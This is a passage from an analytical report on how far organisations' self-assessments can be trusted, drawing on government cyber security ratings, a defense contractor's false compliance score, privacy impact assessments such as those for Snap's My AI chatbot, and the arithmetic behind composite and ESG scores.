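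None of these audits used a random sample. The 18 and 19 agencies were large bodies whose financial controls the auditors were already reviewing. Small agencies have fewer security specialists, so their ratings might be less accurate, but they also have simpler systems to rate. Two figures in the March 2021 audit hint that the overall picture may have been less distorted than the individual errors suggest. Of the agencies that the office had examined in performance audits since 2014, 24% complied with all four mandatory measures. For 2018–19, 72% of all agencies reported that they had not fully implemented the cyber security policy, so presumably 28% reported that they had. The two figures cover different agencies and years, so their closeness could be a coincidence. Still, self-ratings can be wrong for many agencies but roughly correct in total if enough of the errors cancel out.

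### How 92% and 22% can both be reported

Australia published two sets of results for 2024–25 that seem to conflict. In the Department of Home Affairs' *Protective Security Policy Framework (PSPF) Assessment Report 2024–25*, 92% of agencies have an overall rating of "Effective" compliance, 8% are "Moderate" and none are "Low". In ASD's survey, only 22% of government bodies reached Maturity Level 2 across the Essential Eight, up from 15% a year earlier. Agencies reported both sets of results themselves, so neither is an independent check on the other.

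| | Home Affairs report | ASD survey |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered | 100 departments and agencies | 180 bodies: 101 departments and agencies, plus 79 government companies and other corporate bodies |
| What they rated | Six areas of protective security, one of which is technology | Eight technical measures |
| How the overall result works | A single compliance rating across the areas | The level of the weakest measure |
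| Result | 92% effective overall, 79% in technology | 22% at Level 2 or higher |

Much of the difference arises because protective security covers more than technology. It includes matters such as how an agency classifies and disposes of documents, and agencies did well at these. According to IDM's *Legacy IT Still Blocking Government Cyber Uplift*, a trade publication article, 96% of agencies handled information effectively. Technology had the lowest result of the six areas, at 79%.

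Overall scores also depend on how the individual results are combined. In ASD's survey, a body that reaches Level 2 on seven measures and Level 1 on the eighth is at Level 1 overall. While 81% of bodies reached Level 2 for restricting macros (small programs inside Microsoft Office documents, which attackers can abuse), only 34% reached it for two-step login, so no more than 34% could have reached Level 2 overall. ASD justifies this method by arguing that the eight measures complement one another.

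The two groups of respondents also differ, but this cannot explain the whole gap. Level 2 has been compulsory for departments and agencies since July 2022, though not for the 79 corporate bodies. The 22% amounts to about 40 bodies. Even if all of them were departments or agencies, only about 40% of departments and agencies would have reached the compulsory level. Yet 79% reported effective compliance in technology. So at least roughly four in ten agencies called their technology security effective in one exercise and reported in the other that they had not reached the required level.

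The agencies could have done this honestly, since the technology area also covers strategy and the replacement of old equipment, and ASD expects some discrepancy because the two exercises use different models. But a citizen who read only the 92% figure would have formed a much rosier impression than the agencies' more detailed answers support. The Department of Home Affairs encourages that impression by saying that its report "provides assurance to the Australian Government and the Australian public". Ratings that nobody outside the agencies has checked give the public very little assurance. The department has apparently recognized the problem, since it planned a pilot to verify the 2024–25 ratings, citing the "optimism bias commonly associated with self-assessment".

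The 22% may itself be too high. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) counts a body as having reached a level if it uses a substitute, called a compensating control, that protects equally well. *Progress ongoing to improve the Australian Government's cyber resilience* describes the 22% as the result "when compensating controls were considered". In a survey, the respondent judges whether a substitute is equivalent. ASD's specialists carried out only seven maturity assessments in 2024–25, all with high-priority bodies.

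ASD also scans government systems from the internet, which does not depend on anyone's answers. However, these scans cannot easily detect whether staff have too many administrator rights, and their results can change because the scanning itself has improved. Between 2024 and 2025, the measured share of government web servers with effective encryption fell by three percentage points, mostly because ASD had become better at finding badly configured servers.

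### Parliament's own network

The Department of Parliamentary Services runs the Parliament House computer network for 4,817 users, including members of parliament and their staff. According to IDM's *Parliament House Falls Short on Essential Eight*, a 2026 audit found seven of the eight measures below the required standard. The department had relied on substitute, or compensating, controls that did not cover all its systems, and its lists of important information, equipment and risks were out of date. A working group meant to coordinate cyber security had not met during the 12 months that the auditors examined.

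The Australian National Audit Office's *Management of cyber security in the Department of Parliamentary Services* concluded that the department's basic protections were "partly effective". The audit found limited evidence for the department's earlier self-assessments, but the department had tested its controls for the 2024–25 self-assessment. This is an improvement because testing lets a department report its shortcomings accurately even before it fixes them.

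The department had sounded more confident in 2019, after a state-sponsored attack on the same network. It told a parliamentary inquiry that all four mandatory measures had been in place at the time, according to iTnews' *Parliament's 'unique' IT needs blamed for ASD Essential Eight shortfall*. The 2026 audit does not disprove this, because it covers a later period and a stricter standard. If the claim was true, the attackers got in despite those measures, so even an accurate "yes" about basic measures does not mean that a network is safe.

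### From self-assessment to GovAssure in the UK

The UK government decided that self-assessment alone was not enough. It had introduced minimum cyber security standards in 2018, and departments rated themselves in an annual "health check" that nobody independently validated. From these answers the Government Security Group, the part of the Cabinet Office responsible for security, estimated that 25% of government organizations met the minimum standards in 2022. The National Audit Office calls the data limited and subjective. Even so, ministers already knew from self-assessment that most of the government fell short, though not which systems were weak or how weak they were.

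In April 2023 the group replaced the health check with GovAssure. A department first describes its essential services and the threats it faces. It then chooses critical IT systems to assess and agrees with the group on which of two sets of security goals each system must meet. Departments still assess themselves, with staff rating each system and supplying evidence, but they know that an independent assessor will review the ratings and the evidence. The department and the group then agree on a plan for improvement.

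In the first round, which ended in July 2024, 35 organizations assessed 72 systems, and independent assessors reviewed 58 of them. According to the National Audit Office, the results showed that departments had "largely overestimated" their cyber resilience, particularly those with the least mature security. Several basic controls were weak across government, including keeping track of equipment and software, monitoring for attacks and planning how to respond to them. The Government Security Group told ministers that the risk was "extremely high".

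The National Audit Office gives no figure for the overestimate. "Largely" could mean that most departments rated themselves a little too high or that some were far off. Readers could fairly easily allow for a small, consistent overestimate in future self-assessments, but large, unpredictable ones would make the ratings nearly useless without a review. The finding that the weakest departments overestimated most may partly reflect the scale itself, because an organization at the bottom can only err by rating itself too high.

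The 72 systems were also not a random sample, because departments picked them. Most organizations assessed only one to three. The Government Security Group believes the 72 are a small proportion of the government's critical systems but has not tried to count the rest. It also left out "legacy" systems, which are outdated but still in use, because many of the recommended controls would not apply to them. Departments had at least 228 of these in March 2024, and officials gave 63 of them the highest risk rating. Since old systems are often easier to attack, government systems overall were probably less secure than GovAssure's first results suggested, although nobody has measured this.

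Earlier outside checks of the National Health Service had produced harsher results. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack, which locked computers and demanded a ransom, disrupted hospitals across England. By early 2018, NHS Digital, the health service's technology body, had made on-site assessments of 200 NHS trusts, the organizations that run hospitals and other services, and all of them had failed. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported the result in *Cyber-attack on the NHS* (2018). An NHS Digital official told the committee that the standard was high and that some trusts had failed only because they had not installed updates. That explanation offers limited reassurance, because missing updates had let WannaCry in.

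The NHS result is weaker evidence about self-assessment than it first appears, because it compares trusts with a demanding standard, not with what they had said about themselves. The test was also pass/fail, so a trust missing one update would get the same result as a trust with hardly any defenses. It does show that national officials could not have safely assumed, without sending someone to check, that any of the 200 trusts met the standard.

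### The US defense score and MORSECORP

US defense contractors that handle sensitive information must meet 110 security requirements published by NIST, the US standards institute, and report their score to the government. A contractor starts with 110 points and loses five for each unmet requirement that could lead to a serious break-in or the loss of defense information, three if the effect would be more confined, and one if it would be limited or indirect. A contractor that meets none of the requirements scores -203. The Department of Defense labels a score "Low" confidence if it rests only on the contractor's own assessment.

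The scale is easy to misread as a percentage. A contractor that scores 60 has lost 50 points, perhaps by failing ten of the most serious requirements. Scores can also fall below zero, to as low as −203.

MORSECORP, a Massachusetts software company with Army and Air Force contracts, reported a score of 104 in January 2021, six points below the maximum. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its score was -142. The company left the 104 in the government's system until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena. It admitted these facts in a settlement, according to the US Department of Justice's press release *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million to Settle Cybersecurity*.

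Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration*, a law firm's account of the case, adds that the company had failed to implement 78% of the required measures. A generous reading of a few terms is unlikely to explain an error of that size. Ignorance may have contributed at first. The company admitted that until January 2021, the month it submitted its score, it had no consolidated written plan describing its systems' boundaries and how it met the requirements. Without one, it would have had trouble scoring itself accurately even if it wanted to. Its compliance may also have changed in the 18 months between the two assessments, but surely not enough to explain most of the 246-point gap.

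Whatever the company believed in 2021, it could not claim an honest mistake after July 2022. An expert had by then found that its score was wrong, and the company let the government keep relying on it for another 11 months. An honest error can become a misleading claim in this way without any new false statement. If the form had required the company to reconfirm its score every few months, or to report any outside finding that contradicted it, someone would have had to decide much sooner whether to correct it.

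The company's own head of security, Kevin Berich, brought the lawsuit. His allegations included that the company did not use two-step login and that employees handled sensitive information on personal devices. The case illustrates why research on individual self-judgment applies only partly to organizations, because an insider's view of the company's security was much more accurate than its official score. Berich received $851,000 of the settlement. Foley & Lardner notes that the settlement does not indicate any breach of protected information, so the case concerned a false picture of risk rather than proven damage from an attack.

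MORSECORP is a poor guide to how accurate the typical contractor is. The case became public because the error was enormous and an insider went to court, while contractors with accurate scores get no such publicity. The case does show how far a self-reported score can be from an expert's assessment while remaining in an official database.

In a 2026 survey of defense contractors, reported scores rose while confidence in them fell to 65%. A vendor commissioned the survey, and companies that sell compliance services benefit when contractors doubt their scores. Even so, the drop in confidence may not be bad news, because contractors that have studied the requirements closely, or have read about MORSECORP, may have both better security and a more realistic idea of what they could prove to an auditor.

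## Writing an impact assessment: what privacy practice shows

Outsiders could check the cybersecurity scores because each one stood for something they could inspect, such as a setting or a missing update. An impact assessment is harder to check because readers mostly have to judge an argument about what could go wrong and why the planned safeguards are enough. Some of the best-documented examples come from privacy law, where courts and regulators have had to decide whether particular assessments were good enough.

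### What Article 35 requires

Article 35 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organization to write a data protection impact assessment before it uses personal data in a way that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms, especially if the technology is new. Thomas Helbing's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (Article 35 GDPR)*, a lawyer's guide, notes that the organization stays responsible even if it has a data protection officer, who only advises. Regulators can fine the organization for skipping the assessment or doing it incorrectly. The UK kept almost the same rules after it left the EU.

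*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the GDPR, lists four things that every assessment must contain. Suppose an employer wants to rank job applicants with software. The employer must first describe systematically what it will do with their data and why. Second, it must assess whether this is necessary and proportionate, for instance whether it could draw up an equally good shortlist without collecting applicants' social media posts. Third, it must assess the risks to the applicants (not to itself), such as the software rejecting qualified women. Finally, it must set out measures to address those risks.

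In practice, Article 36 also requires organizations to consult the regulator before starting the processing if the risk would stay high even after the planned measures, which assessors call a high residual risk. The literal wording applies whenever the assessment shows that the risk would be high without safeguards. That would send nearly every assessment to the regulator, since organizations only have to write one when the risk is probably high.

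The organization rates that residual risk itself. If it writes "high" rather than "medium", it has to approach the regulator before going ahead and perhaps delay its launch. As with Canada's AI questionnaire, the people filling in the document have a reason to prefer the lower answer.

### Reasons instead of points

The designers of a scored form choose the questions and points in advance, whereas someone writing an assessment has to decide which risks deserve discussion and explain how serious they are. The writer can therefore cover a danger that no form's designer thought of, and readers can follow the reasoning and dispute it. But the writer can also leave out an awkward risk, and two assessments of similar products may be impossible to compare.

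Written assessments still use ratings. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, recommends a grid that combines the likelihood and severity of a harm. The ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024), on a chatbot made by Snap, shows that the regulator also expects organizations to explain where the risk comes from, why they chose each rating, and how far each safeguard reduces the risk.

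A written assessment turns into paperwork when it gives ratings without reasons, or when a team writes the reasons after everyone has agreed on the product. Length is a poor guide to quality because an author can fill pages by naming internal policies without saying what the policies do. Still, one or two pages on a complicated system is a bad sign.

European regulators are making the written assessment somewhat more like a form. In March 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, adopted a common template for public consultation. The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026) has numbered sections for topics such as the data involved, the purposes and any secondary uses. According to the EDPB's *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026), the template should help organizations to structure their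 assessments and make them more uniform. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes draft DPIA template for public consultation* (2026), all EU regulators are expected to accept it readily. Fixed fields make it harder to forget a topic, but a hurried author may stop thinking once every field has something in it.

### Symbolic compliance

The sociologist Lauren Edelman gave the best-known account of how paperwork comes to be treated as compliance. Laws often state a broad goal, such as ending discrimination at work, without saying exactly what employers must do. Employers respond with visible procedures, such as written policies, complaint offices and training. These all look like compliance, though only some of them work. In time, lawyers advise every firm to have them, and judges start to treat their existence as evidence that the firm obeyed the law. Edelman called procedures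 *symbolic* when they look like compliance but have little effect.

Edelman's evidence comes mostly from employment law. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and colleagues analyzed a random sample of 1,024 US federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly deferred to employers' procedures. Court opinions are good evidence of what judges wrote, but they cannot easily show how much discrimination occurred at the firms that won.

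The law professor Ari Waldman applied the idea to privacy in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020) and the book *Industry Unbound* (2021). Waldman argues that privacy professionals, lawyers and software vendors turn vague legal duties into policies, checklists and impact assessments, which companies then present as proof that they protect privacy. The evidence is largely qualitative and comes from interviews and observation in the technology industry. Such research can show how a serious duty is reduced to filling in a form as it passes from lawyers to engineers, but it doesn't measure the share of companies where this happens.

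Grading a large sample of assessments could settle that, but the GDPR does not require organizations to publish theirs, and most don't. *Privacy Impact Assessments in the Wild* (2024), a research review by Leonardo Horn Iwaya and colleagues, found little evidence on how well the assessments work or how widely organizations use them.

Since the E-Government Act of 2002, the United States has required federal agencies to assess new systems that hold personal information and to publish the results where practicable. Much of the evidence on the quality of these assessments still comes from campaigners. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights complains in its *OMB Privacy Impact Assessment Comment* (2024) that assessments often lack important detail and that some agencies release them only in response to freedom of information requests. In its *APA Comments*, EPIC, a privacy group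 that has long tried to force agencies to carry out assessments, describes a consistent failure to comply. Both groups know the documents well, but they look for bad ones, so their complaints do not show how common bad ones are.

Older official figures cover only whether the documents existed. In the government's report for 2006, 16% of the systems that needed an assessment lacked a complete or current one. Agencies supplied the numbers themselves, and the State Department reported assessments for 151% of its systems.

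### Two agencies, one technology

In *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies*, Bamberger and Mulligan (2008) compared two US departments that had the same legal duty and both planned to put radio chips, which a machine can read from a distance, into travel documents. The White House budget office had told agencies to identify privacy risks, discuss alternatives and safeguards, explain their final design, and state what choices they made as a result of the assessment.

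The State Department's assessment of its electronic passport was seven paragraphs long and did not mention the radio chip or its risks. Yet since at least January 2003, officials had been discussing "skimming", which means reading the chip without the owner's knowledge. The department did not request tests for skimming until February 2005, months after completing the assessment. In its proposed rule, it said the chip needed no encryption because it would hold only what was already printed in the passport. That overlooks the difference between showing a passport to an official and broadcasting its contents to someone nearby, who might want to pick out Americans in a crowd.

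After public criticism, the department added encryption, a code to restrict access, and shielding material in the cover. The launch slipped by a year. Outsiders had identified the problems that the assessment was supposed to identify, and by then it was too late to seriously discuss whether to use a radio chip at all.

The Department of Homeland Security wanted to put chips in the forms that foreign visitors carry, to record when the visitors left the country. Its assessments for the program ran to more than 40 pages, with charts that matched each threat to a safeguard. The chip would hold only an identifying number, and the visitor's details would stay in a database. The department's privacy officer met privacy and immigration groups, and the later assessments and the final design reflected points the groups had raised. The department abandoned the chips in 2007. The immediate reason was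 that they could not reliably show who had left, but Bamberger and Mulligan believe the assessment process contributed greatly to the decision.

They credit three conditions. The department had a privacy officer, Nuala O'Connor Kelly, who reported directly to its head and insisted on sending her reports to Congress without White House edits. She had hired lawyers, technologists and other specialists and placed privacy staff in the operating units that made the design decisions. A committee of outside experts could also question officials about their projects. The State Department's senior privacy official, by contrast, was an assistant secretary with many other duties.

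The first two conditions are plausible causes. The third is less certain, because both assessments that Bamberger and Mulligan cite date from 2004 and the department did not announce the committee's first members until February 2005. The committee could hardly have influenced those assessments, though it could have influenced later work on the program.

Bamberger and Mulligan call their analysis preliminary, and with two cases they cannot separate the effect of the office from that of the person running it. After Kelly left, the post was empty for ten months and then went to someone with less privacy experience. The program was also not typical of its department. In the 2006 figures, Homeland Security had no compliant assessment for 76% of the systems that needed one, among the worst rates in the government. One excellent assessment is evidently a poor predictor of the quality of the next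 one from the same organization.

Bamberger and Mulligan also describe how a similar duty became more effective. Since 1970, US agencies have had to write environmental impact statements for major projects, and many initially resisted. Courts then began to halt projects whose statements were inadequate, and a White House council issued increasingly detailed rules. Agency staff credited this outside pressure with making environmental concerns part of ordinary decisions. When Bamberger and Mulligan wrote, nobody had yet challenged a US privacy assessment in court.

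### Bridges: a careful document with a wrong premise

A British court had to judge an impact assessment in a case about facial recognition. South Wales Police used a system that scanned the faces of people passing a camera and compared them with a watchlist, as Addleshaw Goddard's *I spy with my automatic eye* explains. Ed Bridges said the police had scanned him twice, in December 2017 and March 2018. He argued, among other things, that their impact assessment was inadequate. A lower court rejected his claim, and he appealed.

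The police took some care over the assessment. In *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020), the Court of Appeal found some criticisms of it unjustified. The police had explained how the system worked, discussed the right to privacy, and said openly that they intended to process as many faces as possible. They concluded that this would be lawful if officers used the system as described.

The court held that this conclusion was wrong because the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to point the cameras. Because the police had assumed that their rules were adequate, they had not properly assessed the risks of this discretion or proposed measures to deal with them. The court therefore ruled that the assessment did not comply with the Data Protection Act, which has a similar requirement for police.

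Someone checking the document against a list of required headings would probably have passed it. The lower court, which found the facial recognition itself lawful, had also accepted the document. The mistake was in a premise, and finding it took a legal argument about the underlying rules. An organization can't reasonably be expected to find every such mistake in its own reasoning, so it has good reason to show the draft to someone who opposes the project.

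The police had also never checked whether the software made more mistakes with women or ethnic minorities. An officer who reviewed 290 alerts reported seeing no bias, although 82% of the alerts for women were false, compared with 66% of those for men. Some of the false alerts involved two women whose faces the software often mismatched. More importantly, the officer had no data on the people who had walked past without triggering an alert, so nobody could calculate how often the software wrongly flagged each group. The manufacturer would not disclose details of its training data. The court found that the police had breached a separate duty to consider equality, but it did not find that the software was biased. It did not decide whether the impact assessment was also defective for failing to address bias, because that complaint fell outside the grounds of appeal.

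The court declared that the police had acted unlawfully, and the parties thought no other remedy was necessary. The chief constable, quoted in GDPR.report's *Facial recognition technology used unlawfully by South Wales Police, court rules* (2020), called it a judgment "that we can work with". The assessment had recorded why the police thought they could go ahead, but it had not stopped them.

### Snap: four versions, then a fifth

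Snap, which makes the messaging app Snapchat, began considering a chatbot in January 2023. It completed its first impact assessment on February 24 and launched the chatbot, My AI, to paying subscribers three days later. In April it opened My AI to all UK users. On a typical day, more than a third of the early subscribers who used the chatbot were aged 13 to 17.

When the ICO asked informally to see the assessment, Snap declined, calling it a "live document". The regulator then used its legal powers and eventually received four versions. Their risk tables gave one-word ratings such as "probable" and "significant" without explaining them. Snap wrote that its policies virtually eliminated the risk of anyone tracking users' conversations, but did not say what the policies were. The first two versions described the risks as worse for teenagers but included no extra safeguards for them.

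All four versions also rated the residual risk to teenagers as "high" and marked it "accepted". On its face, this meant that Snap should have consulted the ICO before launching. Snap replied that the rating was a clerical error. A senior executive said in a witness statement that the company had settled on "medium" in February and that nobody had noticed the mistake in the later versions. The ICO accepted this but noted inconsistencies in Snap's account and how often such an important error had gone uncorrected.

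If Snap's explanation is true, the most important rating in the document was wrong for three months and no one inside the company relied on it enough to notice. That is a very clear sign that the document was just paperwork. The company may well have assessed the risk seriously in meetings and internal notes, as it maintained, but then it wasn't using the written assessment to make its decisions.

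In October 2023 the regulator issued a preliminary notice that it might stop Snap from using UK users' data for My AI until Snap produced an adequate assessment. Snap sent a fifth version the next month. In it, Snap traced the data step by step through its own systems, OpenAI and Microsoft, analyzed seven general risks, and considered teenagers separately. For each general risk, Snap also listed the safeguards it had rejected and explained why. Some changes reached the product. Snap revised the notice that users see when they first open the chatbot, and later let parents switch My AI off on a teenager's account.

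In May 2024 the ICO decided that the fifth version of Snap's impact assessment met the legal requirements, without endorsing Snap's conclusions. Snap had argued, for example, that people would if anything be more cautious about what they told a chatbot than about what they typed into a search engine. The ICO made no finding on whether this was reasonable, and counted the passage as evidence that Snap had considered the question. Edelman would have recognized the danger that a company can pass such a test with a well-argued mistake. But the ICO did not treat the procedure as proof of safety. It said it had not assessed whether Snap complied with data protection law more generally, so describing My AI as "cleared by the regulator" overstates the decision.

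In *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024), published the same day, the ICO told companies to address the risks of generative AI before bringing products to market. Snap had kept its chatbot available throughout.

### The Dutch government and Microsoft

The Dutch government commissioned an impact assessment of Microsoft Office as a customer. An office in its justice ministry, which negotiates with Microsoft for about 300,000 government workstations, hired the consultancy Privacy Company to examine the software. *Impact assessment shows privacy risks Microsoft Office ProPlus Enterprise* (2018) reports that Office was sending Microsoft between 23,000 and 25,000 types of data about what users did. For example, when someone looked up a word in the online translation service, Microsoft could collect the sentences before and after it. Microsoft had not told users about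 the collection, and administrators could not inspect the data or turn off the collection.

The consultants described eight high risks. While they were writing, Microsoft developed settings that reduced the flow of data and promised a tool for viewing it. The consultants listed the remaining high risks and the steps administrators could take immediately, but conceded that some of these steps were unrealistic.

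The government agreed on an improvement plan with Microsoft before publishing the assessment, and tested the most urgent changes once Microsoft had made them, according to Rijksoverheid's progress report *Memo stand van zaken Microsoft* (2019). In July 2019, Privacy Company reported that the ministry was advising government bodies to avoid the web version of Office and the mobile apps for the time being. At least three of the iPhone apps were sending data to an American marketing company. A year later, Privacy Company's *Assessment MS Office 365 Web & apps* (2020) still found six high risks in the web version and apps, and Microsoft promised further measures.

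The contract also changed. Privacy Company's *New DPIA for the Dutch government and universities on Microsoft Teams* says that Microsoft may now use personal data for only three purposes, which exclude advertising and profiling, and that the government can audit Microsoft. The consultants have repeatedly checked since 2019 whether Microsoft kept its promises. They still found one high risk, which arises when organizations use Teams to exchange certain information.

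The same approach has carried over to AI. De Ranitz's *Microsoft Update*, a post by a Microsoft manager, says that the ministry's office and SURF, the IT cooperative for Dutch education and research, found four high risks in the AI assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot in December 2024. Kimmijser's *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed*, also from Microsoft, reported in May 2026 that a reassessment had found all four mitigated or reduced. Microsoft has an interest in calling the assessment completed, and a fair amount of risk may remain where it was only reduced. Each organization still has to assess its own use.

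The assessment very likely influenced the changes to Office, since Microsoft made specific changes while it was under way and the customer then checked them. Some of the changes might have come anyway, because the Dutch data protection authority had already found that Microsoft broke the law with similar data collection in Windows 10, and the GDPR had just taken effect.

### Which assessments changed a decision

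Timing alone explains little here, even though the law requires the assessment to be done before anyone commits to the project. Snap finished the first version of its assessment before launch, and it had no visible effect, whereas Dutch ministries were already using Office when the consultants started. Starting early probably matters most for large choices that are hard to reverse, such as whether a passport should contain a radio chip.

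The power to say no explains more. The Dutch office could advise ministries to avoid a product, and Microsoft wanted to keep the customer. Snap rewrote its assessment when the ICO threatened to halt the chatbot in the UK. Bamberger and Mulligan don't describe Kelly as having a comparable veto, but the head of her department listened to her, and she could embarrass the department in front of Congress. In South Wales, the police wrote the assessment, ran the system and decided whether their own safeguards were adequate, until Bridges sued.

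It also helps if the person writing the assessment is independent of the project, but that isn't enough. Privacy Company had no product to defend and was working for a customer that wanted to find problems. Its findings were also specific enough to test later. An engineer can check the claim "Microsoft collects the sentences around a word you look up" after the next update, but can't check a rating like "risk to teenagers: medium".

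These cases are well known, and people tend to hear about an assessment only when it fails badly or succeeds against a famous company. An assessment that leads a team to collect less data may leave no public trace. So the cases are better evidence of what can make an assessment work than of how often assessments work.

A reader with only one assessment can still ask what the organization changed because of it, which the White House budget office told American agencies to state in 2003. An author can invent an answer after the fact, so earlier drafts are also worth requesting. Snap copied the same "high" rating from one version of its assessment to the next. A reader could learn this only by comparing the fifth version, which looks thorough on its own, with the first four.

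## Turning answers into a score: arithmetic and the lesson of ESG ratings

Many self-assessments end in a single number, which gives a reader much less to dispute than written reasons would. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) explains how to combine many measurements into one score. The OECD wrote it for comparing countries, but the arithmetic is the same for a company. The handbook accepts that one number is easier to interpret than a long list of results, but warns that the number "may disguise serious failings in some dimensions" if its makers do not show how they built it.

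### The steps from answers to a number

A hypothetical firm assesses the AI assistant it sells to small businesses. On a scale from 1 (improvised) to 5 (well established), it gives itself 5 for governance, 5 for documentation, 4 for testing and 1 for security. To combine these ratings into one score, the tool's designer must make several choices, each based on an assumption that nobody can see in the final number.

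The designer starts by turning answers into numbers, a step called coding. If a form offers "yes for all systems", "yes for some" and "no", the designer might code them as 2, 1 and 0. "Yes for some" then scores half as much as "yes for all systems", however many systems it covers.

Levels are hard to turn into numbers because they are ranks. Level 4 is better than level 3, but nobody has measured how much better, or whether going from 3 to 4 reduces risk as much as going from 1 to 2. Averaging the levels treats every step as equal.

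This matters when someone compares two firms. Suppose a competitor scores 4, 4, 4 and 3, so that both firms average 3.75. If the early steps bring most of the benefit, the five levels might be worth 0, 40, 70, 90 and 100 points, and the competitor leads by 85 to 72.5. If the last steps bring most of the benefit, the levels might be worth 0, 10, 30, 60 and 100, and the first firm leads by 65 to 52.5. The firms' answers are the same in both cases, so the designer decides who is ahead by choosing the spacing, usually without any evidence about which spacing is right.

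The designer also decides how much each area counts. According to the OECD, most combined scores weight every component equally. The OECD notes that equal weights are still weights, and that all weights are "essentially value judgements" whatever the method behind them. Designers can also set weights by accident. If a form has twelve questions about governance and three about security, and the tool averages all the questions, governance counts four times as much as security. Overlapping questions have a similar effect. A firm with good written policies may do well on both governance and documentation, so the same policies raise half of its score.

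Blank answers can also raise the score. If the firm skips the security section and the tool averages the other three areas, the firm scores 4.67, almost a full point more than it would get for an honest answer. If the tool fills the gap with an industry average of, say, 3, the firm scores 4.25. The firm gains nothing by skipping the section only if the tool counts the blank as a 1. That rule gives too low a score to a firm that has good security but no time for the form, though the firm can correct this by answering.

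Finally, many tools cut the score into bands such as red, amber and green. The firm's 3.75 is green if green starts at 3.5 and amber if it starts at 4. Bands also discard information. In an OECD example, anything more than 20% above the average counts as "above average", so a country 25% above it gets the same label as one 300% above it. And if the designer defines green as the best fifth of firms, a fifth of them will always be green, even if every firm's security is terrible.

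### Four ways to combine the same scores

The firm could take the plain average of its four scores, (5 + 5 + 4 + 1) ÷ 4, or a weighted average that gives security 40% of the weight and the other areas 20% each. It could also use the geometric mean, which is the fourth root of the four scores multiplied together (5 × 5 × 4 × 1 = 100), or report only the lowest score. The last two columns of the table show the new result if the firm improves one area by one level.

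| Rule | Score now | Security rises from 1 to 2 | Testing rises from 4 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 3.75 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Average with security at 40% | 3.20 | 3.60 | 3.40 |
| Geometric mean | 3.16 | 3.76 | 3.34 |
| Lowest score | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The plain average hides the weakness most. A buyer who sees 3.75 out of 5 will probably assume the product is solid with minor flaws, when its security is at the bottom of the scale. The average also gives the firm no reason to work on security first, since a point gained in testing raises the score just as much. Strength in one area makes up for weakness in another, which the OECD calls compensation. That is reasonable when the strengths can replace each other, or when many questions are rough measures of one underlying quality and their errors tend to cancel out, but good documentation doesn't keep attackers out of a product with weak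 security.

Even with more weight on security, the score is 3.2, which is above the middle of the scale. Security would have to make up about 73% of the weight before the score fell below 2. A weighted average makes sense if the firm can justify the weights by how customers use the product, for example by giving security more weight because the assistant can read their files. The firm should also set the weights before it knows the scores. The US defense score is also a weighted sum, so it can stay high despite a serious gap.

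The geometric mean is nearly the same number, but it rewards different improvements. Raising security by one level adds 0.60, while raising testing by one level adds only 0.18. The OECD notes that this gives whoever is being scored a greater incentive to improve the weakest area. The geometric mean suits cases where a weakness should count heavily without deciding the whole score, provided the scale has a meaningful zero.

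Maturity levels usually don't have a true zero, so the designer has to choose where the numbering starts. That choice looks harmless, but it can change a geometric mean drastically. If the same five levels had been numbered from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, the firm's scores would be 4, 4, 3 and 0, and the geometric mean would fall from a middling score to 0, the worst possible. A plain average would drop by only one point.

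Using the lowest score as the overall result makes the weakest area easy to see. ASD, the Australian cybersecurity agency, uses this rule for its eight measures. It is the right rule when an attacker needs only one way in, or when a product must meet a minimum in every area before it goes on sale. But it hides the other scores, so a firm that scores 1 in all four areas gets the same result as this one. A single mistaken answer can also decide the outcome, and a team that improves three areas in a year may be discouraged to see no change.

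For a customer deciding whether to trust the assistant with its files, the lowest score is the most useful of the four results. But the firm could print all four area scores, which take up hardly more space than one number. For longer lists, Mazziotta and Pareto (2022) propose reporting a range instead of a single value, with a width that depends on how much compensation the reader will allow. Applied loosely to this firm, their method would give a range from 1, with no compensation, to 3.75, with full compensation. When the range is that wide, the reader should look at the individual scores.

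### What goes into an ESG rating

ESG ratings use this kind of arithmetic on a much larger scale. Specialist firms, working mainly for investors, score companies on environmental, social and governance matters, such as pollution, working conditions and how the board oversees the managers. By 2020, more than 3,000 investors with over $100 trillion between them had signed a commitment to take ESG information into account.

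An outside firm decides a company's ESG rating, so it isn't a self-assessment, but much of the information behind it comes from the company. *“E” Ratings and Negative Environmental Performance* (Marshall, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) contrasts ESG ratings with credit ratings, which are judgments of how likely a borrower is to default. Credit raters work mostly from standardized, audited accounts, whereas ESG raters rely on estimates or on companies' own reports, which are hard to cross-check.

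Many of the reporting standards are voluntary and compete with one another, so companies have had wide discretion over what to report. A company with an embarrassing accident rate might publish a long account of its safety training. Even a completely independent rater can end up scoring the company's own description of itself.

### How much six raters disagree

The best-known study of ESG ratings is *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022). It uses ratings from six prominent raters (KLD, Sustainalytics, Moody's ESG, S&P Global, Refinitiv and MSCI) and all 709 separate measurements, or indicators, behind them. Its main analysis covers the 924 companies that all six scored in 2014.

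The correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, a level at which two ratings share only about 29% of their variation. Agreement was lowest on governance, with an average correlation of 0.30, compared with 0.42 on social matters and 0.53 on the environment. Another rater could score a company in Sustainalytics' top 10% as below average. Two investors who relied on different raters would therefore often hold different shares, even if both wanted the same kind of company.

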